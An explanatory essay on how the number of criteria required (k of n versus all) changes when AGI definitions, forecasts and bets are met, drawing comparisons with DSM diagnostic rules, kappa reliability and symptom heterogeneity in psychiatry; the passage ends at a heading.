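Barnett's worst mistake was about MATH. He had relied on descriptions of it as a difficult, competition-level dataset and on the best score, which was 6.9%. That score had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. After Google announced a much better result in 2022, he downloaded the problems and found that many needed only substitution and arithmetic. He cut his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%. He said the dataset had been surprisingly easy, more than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

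With a two-of-seven rule, misjudging the two easiest items is enough to get the date wrong, even if the forecast for the robot is right. With an all-of rule, the date would have depended on the robot or the car, and Barnett's mistakes about MATH and APPS would have made no difference. Drafters with limited time should therefore study the criterion they expect to be met k-th and a few on either side of it, which for an all-of rule means the hardest ones.

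The two physical milestones also require published evidence. Someone has to release a video or report from which readers can work out the robot's speed and error rate, and Tesla has to publish statistics that include the mistakes human drivers prevented. A machine might do the job long before anyone publishes good enough figures, so a criterion may not count as met until well after the ability arrives.

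#### Fifty-seven criteria in one

The MMLU milestone was itself an all-of test, because a system had to score above 80% on each of the 57 subjects. Metaculus' harder question requires only a high average. GPT-4's average of 86.4% in March 2023 doesn't show that it met the milestone, since a system could have that average with 87% on 56 subjects and about 53% on the other one.

A system with a 99% chance of clearing 80% on each subject would have only a 56% chance of clearing it on all of them, if the chances are independent. Some of MMLU's answer keys are also wrong, especially in virology, so a system that knew the subject perfectly could still fall short. A strict reader might therefore not count this milestone as met by 2025. The bet would still have the same outcome, because two other milestones had already been met.

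#### What the milestones were for

Barnett thought that a system close to AGI would find the seven milestones easy, and that AGI therefore couldn't be near if hardly any of them had occurred. A small k suits that purpose. He and Besiroglu didn't present the milestones as a definition of AGI. Some readers objected that the physical items don't belong on such a list. One said that an AGI could become dictator of every country without being able to wash dishes. Another expected a dangerous system to come from very strong software engineering, with little need for the detailed modelling of the physical world that driving requires.

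If they are right, a rule that required all seven could trip long after the danger it was meant to warn about. The two-of-seven rule would have tripped in time, but Barnett would have regarded that as a false alarm, because he thought there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy.

### Three of five and eight of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022. Musk had said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Marcus listed five things he thought AI still wouldn't be able to do in that year, and said Musk would win if it could do any three:

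1. watch a film and explain what is going on
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
3. work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
4. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
5. convert mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check

Musk didn't take the bet. Four of its five tasks need only software, so AI can meet a three-of-five or four-of-five threshold without any progress in robotics. A five-of-five threshold also requires a robot that can cook.

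In January 2025 forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They gave the novel task a 99% chance and the proof task 90%. The chance of achieving all five tasks was therefore at most 90%, and probably far lower because of the cooking task.

Marcus found a taker for a longer list at the end of 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks, of which AI must be able to do eight by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They divided the tasks into three levels:

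- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations; learn a new video game within minutes or hours and solve puzzles in it.
- **Human experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
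- **The most proficient humans:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert arbitrary proofs into a checkable form.

The value of k, the number of tasks required, determines how many of the hardest ones a system must complete. The first two levels contain six tasks, so a system could satisfy "six of ten" without completing any at the highest level. "Eight of ten" requires at least two of the top four. "Ten of ten" requires a set of achievements that no single human has, which would be an odd condition for matching human generality. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. A reader replied that the books, screenplays and discoveries verge on superintelligence and require more than AGI.

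The proofs task is another all-of rule inside a k-of-n rule. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, Marcus and Brundage limited the task to proofs that build on mathematics already in formal libraries, or close to it, and required success on all 20 papers. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel acceptable to both will judge the result, and it can consult anyone and take months to decide. Using a completely separate system for each task isn't allowed, but some tailoring is.

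The judges are to ask whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. If Metaculus' easier question had a similar clause, its Montezuma's Revenge requirement might already be met, since the judges could ask whether a modest effort would produce a model that can play the game.

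At these stakes, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 people forecasting the bet on Metaculus gave him a 17% chance. The gap between these figures somewhat overstates the disagreement, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and they describe the odds as a test of Brundage's stated views. The forecast is also nearly two years old.

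On the same site, the probability of "three of five by 2030" was 96%, and that of "eight of ten by the end of 2027" was 17%. The second list has a deadline about two years earlier, but it also adds three of the hardest tasks and requires a larger share of the list to be completed.

### How many years the choice of k is worth

Only the easier Metaculus question and the Barnett-Besiroglu list have enough dated results to recalculate. The gaps in this table start at the date the threshold is crossed under the rule as written.

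| List | Rule | When it trips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | All four (as written) | September 2027, median forecast | |
| | Any three | 2025, by Mollick's count | About 2½ years earlier |
| | Any two | 2023, by Mollick's count | About 4½ years earlier |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Any two (as written) | July 2025 at the latest | |
| | Any one | 2024 at the latest | Up to a year earlier |
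| | Any six, or all seven | After 2025 | At least 5 months later |

"Any six" and "all seven" can't be distinguished yet, because reaching six milestones requires the robot or the car, and neither is done. The final gap is a minimum and will keep growing until one of them is done.

On both lists, AI systems passed the written and mathematical tests within a few years of one another, but the items that required acting in a game or a physical space took longer. When a list includes both kinds, the date the threshold is crossed depends mostly on whether k is large enough to require the slower items. Raising k from two to three among the written tests may delay that date by a year or so, while the increase that first requires a robot could delay it by several years.

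### Asking about tasks or asking about jobs

Surveys of experts show even larger gaps, some of which are unrelated to the rule. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They randomly assigned some to estimate when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others to estimate when every occupation would become fully automatable. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the second group's in 2116.

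Both questions say "every", and an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do all tasks better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The respondents put it 69 years later. They were assigned their questions at random, so the difference must come mainly from how the questions were framed. Perhaps "every task" sounds like a general level of ability, while "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs that would be hard to automate. A drafter who quotes 2047 as the date for AGI should also say which question it comes from.

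These dates are now mostly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent panel's forecasts for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events).

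This milestone doesn't require a robot, yet its dates are at least 16 years later than Metaculus' median for a list that does. Part of the gap may come from the two forecasts being made by different groups. But the panel's milestone is also an all-of rule over a much longer list, with a cutoff that nine out of ten professionals would not reach.

The panel's dates may also be too late because most groups of forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short record for correcting a forecast for the 2040s, especially if the last few occupations are hard for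 AI for reasons that recent benchmarks don't capture.

### When the target gets close

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that the differences between definitions of AGI matter more as AGI gets nearer. When AGI seemed fifty years away, it hardly mattered if two definitions would be met three years apart, because nobody could forecast that precisely. The same gap matters a great deal when one of the definitions is expected to be met next year.

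Whether Barnett's own forecasts fit this depends on how one measures the gap. In 2023 he said that if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over the previous two years. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The gap between the two dates shrank from 40 years to 22, but the later date went from being about five times as far away as the earlier one in 2021 to twelve times as far away in 2023.

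The Metaculus medians show a similar but less clear pattern. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the gap between the dates for the weak and general questions shrank by two and a half years. But the general date went from nearly four times as far away as the weak one to nearly five times, though the ratio dipped in June. So Irving's point seems right if the gap is measured relative to the time remaining, but wrong, at least in these two cases, if it is measured in years.

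For someone drafting a contract, the time remaining usually matters most. If an agreement expires at the end of 2028, the October medians place the weak threshold within its term and the general one almost two years after it ends. If the agreement ran until 2060, both medians would fall within its term, and the parties could have signed without noticing that they meant different thresholds.

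## Whether judges agree, and what psychiatry saw when it changed its rules

Two parties who have agreed to the same threshold can still disagree about whether a system has crossed it. Marcus and Brundage left that decision to a panel, and Metaculus' easier question leaves disputes to a vote of three people. Each procedure produces a single verdict, so nobody will learn whether another panel would have decided differently. Psychiatrists have been testing since the 1960s whether they reach the same diagnoses as one another. They have also loosened some of their rules and tightened others, so their records show some of the effects of changing a rule.

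### From descriptions to lists

The first two editions of the DSM, in 1952 and 1968, contained no criteria. As *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* explains, they briefly described each disorder, and clinicians judged how closely a patient fit the description. Clinicians found this easy to use, but studies in the 1960s traced poor agreement between them to the lack of criteria. When researchers standardised how clinicians made diagnoses, they also found that statistics on how common disorders were in different countries had been wrong.

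A group at Washington University in St Louis, led by Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, wrote explicit criteria instead. *An insider's view of the new diagnostic and statistical manual* recounts that the group published them in 1972 and that psychiatrists named them after John Feighner, then a trainee. The current definitions of depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia descend directly from the Feighner criteria, according to *On the diagnostic and neurobiological origins of bipolar disorder*.

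DSM-III extended this approach to the whole manual in 1980. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* describes how the task force concentrated on reliability and left validity for later, hoping that the first would lead to the second. That hope was only partly reasonable, because clinicians can reliably assess a criterion even when the people who meet it have different diseases. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier and colleagues, 2013) gives fever as an example.

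### Agreement beyond chance

If two clinicians separately interviewed the same 100 patients and decided which of them had depression, they would agree about some patients even if they were guessing. Kappa, the statistic that the Heidelberg exam study used, corrects for agreement by chance.

| | B diagnoses depression | B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A diagnoses depression** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
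| **A doesn't** | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 70 patients. If each had handed out 30 diagnoses at random, they would both have said yes to 9% of patients (0.3 × 0.3) and no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), and so agreed on 58%. Kappa compares the actual agreement, $p_o$, with this chance agreement, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.29.$$

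Although the clinicians agreed on 70% of cases, B confirmed only half of A's 30 diagnoses. Their agreement was 12 percentage points above chance, while perfect agreement would have been 42 points above it.

Raw agreement overstates reliability even more when a verdict is rare. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose five patients out of 100, but only one patient is diagnosed by both. They still agree on 92 patients, the one they both diagnosed and the 91 that neither did, but kappa is 0.16. A panel assessing 100 AI systems could report very high agreement for the same reason if nearly all the systems obviously fall short.

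### Personality disorders go from all to some

DSM-III used all-of rules for several personality disorders. A diagnosis of schizoid personality disorder, a lasting detachment from other people, required every item on the list. DSM-III-R, the 1987 revision, required any four of seven items.

Thomas Widiger and Allen Frances argued in the 1980s that a personality disorder is more like a prototype, which patients resemble to different degrees, than a class with strict entry conditions. *The DSM-III-R personality disorders* (1988), which they co-wrote with others, discusses the switch to k-of-n rules along with several other changes. The revisers also tried to make the lists for different disorders overlap less and to reduce how much clinicians had to infer. A before-and-after comparison therefore measures the combined effect of all the changes.

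Leslie Morey compared the two editions in *Personality disorders in DSM-III and DSM-III-R* (1988) and found that they often gave different diagnoses. DSM-III-R covered more of the patients with personality disorders, but many more of them qualified for several disorders at once. The criteria within each list correlated with one another about as strongly as before.

We would expect looser rules to produce this extra overlap. If two unrelated disorders each go from 10% of patients to 20%, the share with both goes from 1% to 4%. Overlap between diagnoses grew even though the revisers had reduced the overlap between the lists.

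Morey's study concerned who qualified. *Comparison between personality disorder diagnoses in DSM-III and DSM-III-R* (1989) also measured whether clinicians agreed, using 97 day patients diagnosed under both editions. Reliability was equally good under both, although the diagnoses changed a lot:

- **Schizoid** diagnoses rose from none to five.
- **Schizotypal** diagnoses, which involve odd beliefs and behaviour, fell by 40%.
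- **Histrionic** diagnoses, which involve dramatic, attention-seeking behaviour, fell by two-thirds.

Only the schizoid figure fits the explanation that more people qualified because an all-of rule became a k-of-n rule. But four of the five patients had just lost a schizotypal diagnosis. DSM-III had not allowed a schizoid diagnosis for anyone with schizotypal eccentricities, so ending that exclusion may explain some of the rise.

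Schizotypal disorder already required a minimum number of features from a list, and DSM-III-R raised that minimum from four to five. Widiger later reported that the share of patients diagnosed fell from 11% to 1% after this change. Changing the minimum by one can therefore matter as much as switching to a different kind of rule, at least when many patients are close to the cutoff.

The 1989 study also found that the new criteria separated patients with severe and milder personality disorders more clearly by how they responded to treatment. This is some evidence that validity improved while reliability stayed the same, though it comes from a small group at one point in their treatment.

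### Autism goes from some towards all

DSM-5 moved autism in the other direction in 2013. Under DSM-IV, a diagnosis of autistic disorder required six of twelve symptoms, including at least two of four social symptoms, one of four involving communication and one of four involving repetitive behaviour or narrow interests. DSM-5 merged the social and communication symptoms into three broader criteria and required all three, plus two of the four symptoms involving repetitive behaviour or narrow interests.

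For Scientific American's *By the Numbers*, the astronomer Joshua Peek counted the combinations of symptoms that satisfy each rule and found 2,027 for DSM-IV and 11 for DSM-5. In a talk, the psychologist Fred Volkmar had given the figures as 2,688 and six. His six matches the number of ways to have exactly two of the four repetitive symptoms, while Peek's 11 also includes the combinations of three or four.

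Most of the fall from 2,027 qualifying combinations to 11 comes from the shorter list. Twelve symptoms allow 4,096 combinations of present and absent, while seven criteria allow only 128. About 49% of the possible combinations qualified under DSM-IV and 9% qualify under DSM-5, so by this measure DSM-5 is about six times as strict, not 184 times. Neither ratio estimates how many people lose a diagnosis, because some combinations are common and others are rare. Scientific American points out that people with autism almost always have both social and communication difficulties, which is why the two were merged.

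#### From 61% to 93%

Volkmar, James McPartland and Brian Reichow published a study in 2012 that alarmed many families. They compared the symptoms recorded on old checklists for 657 people with autism-related diagnoses in the DSM-IV field trial with a draft of the DSM-5 criteria. Under the draft, 61% still qualified for a diagnosis. The share was 76% for autistic disorder, 25% for Asperger's disorder and 28% for PDD-NOS, a fallback diagnosis for people who didn't meet the full criteria for any of the others. People with an IQ of 70 or above were more likely to lose their diagnosis. The draft correctly excluded 95% of the 276 people without autism in the comparison group.

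A study the same year by Marisela Huerta, Catherine Lord and colleagues found that 91% still qualified, according to The Transmitter's *Proposed guidelines won't miss autism cases, study says*. The study used data on 4,453 children with these diagnoses and 690 with other conditions, according to Psychiatric News, the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper. The data came from detailed interviews with parents and structured observations of the children.

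Both teams applied the draft criteria to people who already had a diagnosis, so the rule can't explain the difference between 61% and 91%. Part of the difference probably comes from the records. If an old checklist didn't ask clearly about a symptom, the person may seem not to have it, and when all three social criteria are compulsory, one such omission is enough to exclude someone. Huerta and colleagues had fuller records and two sources of information.

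Volkmar and Reichow's (2013) review, *Autism in DSM-5*, describes a study by Mazefsky and colleagues that supports this explanation. The researchers applied the same new criteria to the same nearly 500 participants without intellectual disability, but varied the information they used. With both the parent interview and the observation, 93% of participants met the criteria. Fewer did with the interview alone, and fewer still with the observation alone.

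The amount of evidence required for each criterion also matters. Kent, Carrington and colleagues (2013) noted in *Diagnosing Autism Spectrum Disorder* that no earlier study had considered this, and they tested versions of the DSM-5 rule that differed in how many interview items a person needed to meet each criterion.

Later studies mostly found smaller falls in diagnoses than the first ones did. Across 14 early studies, the average fall was 31%, with a range from 7% to 68%. By 2019 the average across 33 studies was 21%. In *DSM-5 criteria for autism spectrum disorder maximizes diagnostic sensitivity and specificity*, a study of preschool children, 95% of those with autism met the new criteria, but so did 22% of those without it.

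#### Which part of the rule excluded people

The three compulsory social criteria may not explain all of these losses, because DSM-5 also doubled the minimum number of repetitive symptoms and abolished PDD-NOS. *Examination of the DSM-5* (Taheri, 2014) describes a review of 131 children's files in which 82% of those with autistic disorder met the new criteria, compared with 18% of those with PDD-NOS. Many of the children with PDD-NOS had presumably never met the full DSM-IV rule either, and had a diagnosis because DSM-IV included a category for children who fell short of it.

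Results from one clinic in the DSM-5 field trials also suggest that the social criteria were not the main obstacle to an autism diagnosis. At Stanford, 26% of patients had an autism-related diagnosis under DSM-IV and 19% under DSM-5. Regier and colleagues found that most of the patients who lost the diagnosis moved to a new one, social communication disorder, which covers people who have social communication problems but not repetitive behaviour, so the repetitive symptoms were probably the obstacle for them. At the other clinic, Baystate in Massachusetts, the share hardly changed, from 23% to 24%. Stanford may not be typical, because across the studies published by 2019, fewer than a third of the people who lost an autism diagnosis would have qualified for social communication disorder.

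Two early studies proposed fixing this by requiring four of the seven criteria instead of five. Volkmar and Reichow don't say whether all-of or k-of-n rules are better. They expected the new rule to bring the diagnosis closer to the classic autism that Leo Kanner described in 1943, and they worried that children whose difficulties appear only as social demands increase would have to wait longer for help.

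### The same rule in different clinics

The field trials tested how well clinicians at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada agreed when using the DSM-5 criteria. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing about any earlier diagnosis. Each then filled in a computerised checklist of symptoms.

Regier and colleagues rated the kappa as "very good" (0.60 to 0.79) for five of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients, "good" (0.40 to 0.59) for nine, "questionable" (0.20 to 0.39) for six and "unacceptable" (below 0.20) for three.

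| Diagnosis | Highest clinic | Lowest clinic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
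| Major depression (adults) | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Mixed anxiety and depression (adults) | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

The rule is the same across each row, so it can't explain the differences between clinics. For bipolar I disorder, borderline personality disorder and mild neurocognitive disorder, those differences are too large to be due to chance, so the patients and clinicians must account for most of them. A proposed childhood diagnosis involving severe irritability had a kappa of 0.49 at a clinic that drew mainly on hospital inpatients, but 0.06 and 0.11 at two that drew mainly on outpatients. Regier and colleagues think clinicians can recognise the disorder more reliably when it is severe and they can watch the patient over time.

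The result for major depression surprised people most because the diagnosis is so common. Its kappa was 0.28, close to the 0.29 in the two-clinician example. Between 19% and 37% of adults at the four clinics received the diagnosis. If the share is about 30%, a second clinician will confirm a first clinician's diagnosis of depression only about half the time.

People with quite different symptoms can satisfy the five-of-nine rule for depression, but that kind of flexibility doesn't always make a diagnosis unreliable. An enormous number of symptom combinations can also satisfy the criteria for PTSD, which was one of the most reliable diagnoses in the trials. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* points out that DSM-5 had not changed the depression criteria, yet Psychiatric News reported in 2012 that the scores were lower than in previous trials. Those earlier trials had used the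 same kind of rule, so something else must explain the fall.

One likely reason is that the patients had several problems at once, and the trials did not try to exclude such patients. Regier and colleagues describe how a thorough clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and an alcohol problem in someone whose symptoms another clinician attributes entirely to PTSD. The two clinicians would then agree only on PTSD. At the Houston clinic, at least one clinician diagnosed depression in 27 of the 39 patients recruited for mild brain injury and in 28 of the 57 recruited for depression. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, pointed out that depression and anxiety can change over several weeks, so two clinicians could reach different diagnoses in separate interviews without either making a mistake.

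#### Separate interviews and shared transcripts

Many earlier studies had two clinicians judge the same interview. In *Moving Toward DSM-5*, Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues (2010) objected that this method left out major sources of error, such as interviewers using the criteria differently and patients giving different answers on different days.

The autism results suggest how much the method of testing agreement can matter. In the review of 131 files, raters agreed on 97% of the overall DSM-5 diagnoses. With 62% of the children qualifying, that gives a kappa of about 0.94. When clinicians in the field trials interviewed patients separately, kappa for autism was 0.69. The patients were different, so the method may not explain the whole gap, but reading the same file is clearly an easier test of agreement than conducting separate interviews.

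How clinicians gather information also affects how often they make a diagnosis. *Differences Between Clinical and Research Practices in Diagnosing Borderline Personality Disorder* found that clinicians rarely diagnosed the disorder after a routine first appointment, but did so much more often when they saw the results of a detailed structured interview.

Vague or overlapping criteria also cause disagreement, and changing the number of criteria required would not fix this. *Face validity of the DSM-III-R personality disorders* describes an exercise in which researchers shuffled all 142 criteria and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to match each one to its disorder. The average clinician got 66% right. They had particular trouble telling histrionic from narcissistic disorder, and avoidant from dependent disorder.

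Better wording can improve agreement without changing the type of rule. DSM-III-R and DSM-IV both used k-of-n rules for autism. *The Diagnosis of Autism* reports that in the DSM-IV field trial, with over 100 raters and nearly 1,000 cases, less experienced clinicians agreed better when they used the draft DSM-IV criteria.

The DSM revisions are good evidence that changing a rule changes who qualifies, but only weak evidence that it changes how well judges agree. The study of 97 day patients came closest to a direct test, and it found no visible difference in reliability between the types of rule. The field trials never compared an all-of version of depression with the five-of-nine version, so a modest effect remains possible.

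### How high kappa has to be

Psychiatrists disagreed about what would count as a good result even before the field trials were reported. Kupfer, Regier and their colleagues expected lower scores than in the DSM-IV trials, which had used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians. They thought it fairer to compare the scores with those for other medical diagnoses made in ordinary practice. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a reply in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, objected that other fields didn't accept such low scores. Researchers studying skin lesions in children, for example, had called a kappa of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor", a range that mostly counts as "good" on the DSM-5 scale. The reply called accepting lower values a step backward for psychiatry.

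The two sides were partly answering different questions. Kupfer and colleagues were right that a kappa from ordinary clinics shouldn't be compared with one from a carefully arranged study. The difference in setting explains why a kappa is low, but it doesn't make the diagnosis more dependable for the patient.

A low kappa matters more when a verdict can't be corrected later. A doctor who sees a patient again next month can correct a mistaken diagnosis, and Regier and colleagues suggest that one assessment may not be enough for disorders with kappas between 0.20 and 0.59. A contract that pays out once, on one panel's verdict, allows no such correction. It would pay out on a yes even if a second panel would confirm that verdict only half the time.

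### Two judges and one disputed criterion

Suppose two judges assess an AI system against ten criteria and disagree on only one, its ability to plan. Whether their verdicts differ depends on how many of the other nine criteria the system meets.

| Undisputed criteria met | "All ten" | "At least eight" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | judges split | both pass it |
| 8 | both fail it | both pass it |
| 7 | both fail it | judges split |
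| 6 or fewer | both fail it | both fail it |

Under a rule that requires at least k of n criteria, judges who disagree about one criterion reach different verdicts only if the system meets exactly k − 1 of the others. Under the all-of rule, this happens only if the system meets all nine others.

Which rule splits the judges more often therefore depends on the systems they are judging. If each undisputed criterion has an independent 90% chance of being met, the judges split 39% of the time under "all ten" and 17% under "at least eight". If the chance is 70%, they split 4% of the time under "all ten" and 27% under "at least eight".

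A panel using an all-of rule could therefore agree almost every time for years because every system it saw lacked several abilities. As systems improved, the judges would start to disagree about the verdict, even if they were no worse at assessing planning than before. Someone who looked only at the verdicts might wrongly attribute both the early agreement and the later disputes to the rule.

To avoid this, a panel should measure agreement on each criterion before combining the results. *DSM-III personality disorders* (1986) rated 131 patients on every criterion of every personality disorder and calculated each criterion's reliability. If kappa were 0.8 for nine of the AGI criteria and 0.3 for planning, rewriting the planning criterion would probably help more than changing k.

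The panel also needs to know why its judges disagree. They could all grade the same transcripts first, which would show whether they interpret the criterion the same way. Separate teams could then test the same system with their own prompts and tools. If agreement was high on the transcripts but low between the teams, the cause would be the testing or a system that performs differently from run to run, and clearer wording for the criterion wouldn't help much.

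The card-sorting exercise with the 142 criteria would be easy to adapt. Someone drafting a definition of general AI capability could shuffle the test tasks for "planning", "reasoning" and "adaptation", ask judges which ability each task belongs to, and rewrite any criteria the judges keep confusing.

But estimating kappa precisely requires a fair number of cases, and there are only a few frontier models at any time. Even the DSM-5 field trials, with more than 2,000 patients, didn't produce precise estimates for eight of their diagnoses. An AGI panel could practise on older models and on versions of current ones with some tools or memory removed. Many of these should be one criterion above or below the cutoff, because systems that obviously pass or fail reveal little about how the panel will handle a close case.

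When a real system is at the cutoff, the panel can limit its extra testing to the disputed criteria. In the planning example, under "at least eight", more planning tests are worth running if the system meets seven of the other nine criteria, but not if it meets all nine, because it then passes whatever the judges decide about planning.

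## Whether the systems that pass have anything in common

Suppose a panel agrees about every criterion and passes two systems under a rule that requires at least eight of ten abilities. One lacks planning and memory, and the other lacks vision and hearing. The panel's verdicts are reliable, but the systems differ on four of the ten abilities. Somebody who knows only that both passed can't name any ability that either one has.

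### Counting the ways to pass

A k-of-n rule has a passing profile for every way of meeting exactly k criteria, every way of meeting k + 1, and so on up to n:

$$\text{passing profiles} = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}.$$

Two systems that each meet k criteria have 2k passes between them. The list has only n criteria, so when 2k is larger than n, some of the passes must be on the same ones:

$$\text{criteria shared by any two} \ge \max(0,\ 2k - n).$$

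| Rule | Example | Passing profiles | Criteria any two passing systems must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | Borderline personality disorder | 256 | 1 |
| Eight of ten | Marcus and Brundage's bet | 56 | 6 |
| Three of five | The bet Marcus offered Musk | 16 | 1 |
| Two of seven | Barnett and Besiroglu's bet | 120 | None |
| All n | Any all-of rule | 1 | n |

The number of profiles is a poor guide to how much passing systems share. "Two of seven" allows fewer than half as many profiles as "five of nine", yet two systems can pass it without sharing any item on the list. A drafter who wants any two passing systems to share at least half the list must set k to at least three-quarters of n.

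The guaranteed overlap also shrinks as more systems pass. Under "eight of ten", each system can miss two criteria, so three systems must share at least four, and four systems must share at least two. Five systems might share none, if no criterion is core and each system misses two that the others meet.

### 227 kinds of depression and 636,120 kinds of PTSD

The five-of-nine rule for major depression would allow 256 symptom profiles, but at least one of the symptoms must be low mood or loss of interest. This excludes the 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 profiles made up of only five, six or seven of the other seven symptoms, leaving 227. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* treats such counts as upper bounds, since some combinations may never occur in patients.

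Under the formula, any two people with depression share at least one criterion, but they may not share a symptom. Suppose one has low mood, insomnia, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness and poor concentration. Another has lost interest in things, sleeps too much, eats too little, is restless and thinks about suicide. They share only the criterion of disturbed sleep, which they meet in opposite ways. An AGI criterion such as "reasoning" could have the same problem if one system met it through mathematics and another through law.

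Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has many more profiles because its criteria come in groups, and the combinations in each group multiply. DSM-5 requires a traumatic event and enough symptoms from each of four groups:

| Symptom group | Minimum | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, such as flashbacks and nightmares | 1 of 5 | 31 |
| Avoidance of reminders | 1 of 2 | 3 |
| Negative thoughts and mood | 2 of 7 | 120 |
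| Being on edge | 2 of 6 | 57 |

Multiplying these gives the number in the title of Galatzer-Levy and Bryant's 2013 article, *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. Under DSM-IV, which required one of five symptoms, three of seven and two of five, the count was 31 × 99 × 26 = 79,794. Galatzer-Levy and Bryant objected that this eightfold increase worsened an already ill-defined diagnosis.

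As with the autism criteria, though, most of the change comes from the length of the list. DSM-5 added three symptoms, which multiplies the number of possible combinations by eight. The share of combinations that satisfy the symptom rule stayed at about 61%.

Two people with PTSD may have no symptoms in common, because the diagnosis requires a minimum number of symptoms from each of four groups, and two people can meet every minimum with different symptoms. Clinicians in the field trials still diagnosed it reliably.

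### The profiles real patients have

Zimmerman and colleagues looked for the 227 depression profiles in 1,566 psychiatric outpatients and found 170 of them, according to *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021).

Fried and Nesse's *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015) used more detailed data on 3,703 outpatients in STAR\*D, a large American treatment trial. The data distinguished opposites such as insomnia and oversleeping, which allowed 4,096 combinations of symptoms, some with too few symptoms for a diagnosis. The patients had 1,030 of these combinations, and the most common one covered only 1.8% of patients. Almost half of the combinations (501) occurred in just one patient each, and those patients made up 14% of the total.

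These counts make the patients sound more different than they were, because two people who differ in only one symptom count as having different profiles. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues also report how common each symptom was among 2,496 STAR\*D patients who met the criteria on a detailed rating scale. Of these, 93% had low mood, 91% had insomnia and 88% had trouble concentrating. Two randomly chosen patients share almost five of the twelve symptoms on average, calculated by adding up the squared frequencies. That is much more than the guaranteed minimum, which describes the pair with the least in common.

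Adding a second list didn't make the patients more alike. The DSM lets clinicians describe a depression as "melancholic" if the patient also has enough symptoms from another list. The 1,053 melancholic patients had 646 distinct symptom profiles and the 1,443 others had 891, or about 0.6 profiles per patient in both groups. Adding another some-of-the-list requirement to a loose definition of AGI may likewise fail to make the systems that pass more alike.

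### What a mixed label costs

*Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* attributes the field's slow progress to this hidden variety. By 2015, geneticists had not reliably linked any gene variants to the diagnosis, and antidepressants worked no better than placebo for most patients. If "depression" covers several conditions, a drug that works for only one of them will look weak in a trial that includes patients with all of them. If a drug helps half of the patients and does nothing for the rest, its average effect is half as large as in the patients it helps, and detecting it takes about four times as many people as a trial of only those patients would.

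The genetic part of this argument now looks weaker. Much larger studies have since linked hundreds of variants to depression, each with a tiny effect. This suggests that a mixed label makes discoveries harder but doesn't prevent them.

A safeguard that works on one system that passes an "eight of ten" rule may not work on another. Suppose a developer finds that deleting a system's records after each session keeps it from pursuing long-term plans. If that system passed without a lasting memory, the finding is weak evidence that the safeguard would work on a passing system that has one. A regulator who recommended the safeguard for "AGI systems" would be assuming a similarity that the rule doesn't guarantee.

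#### Three replies

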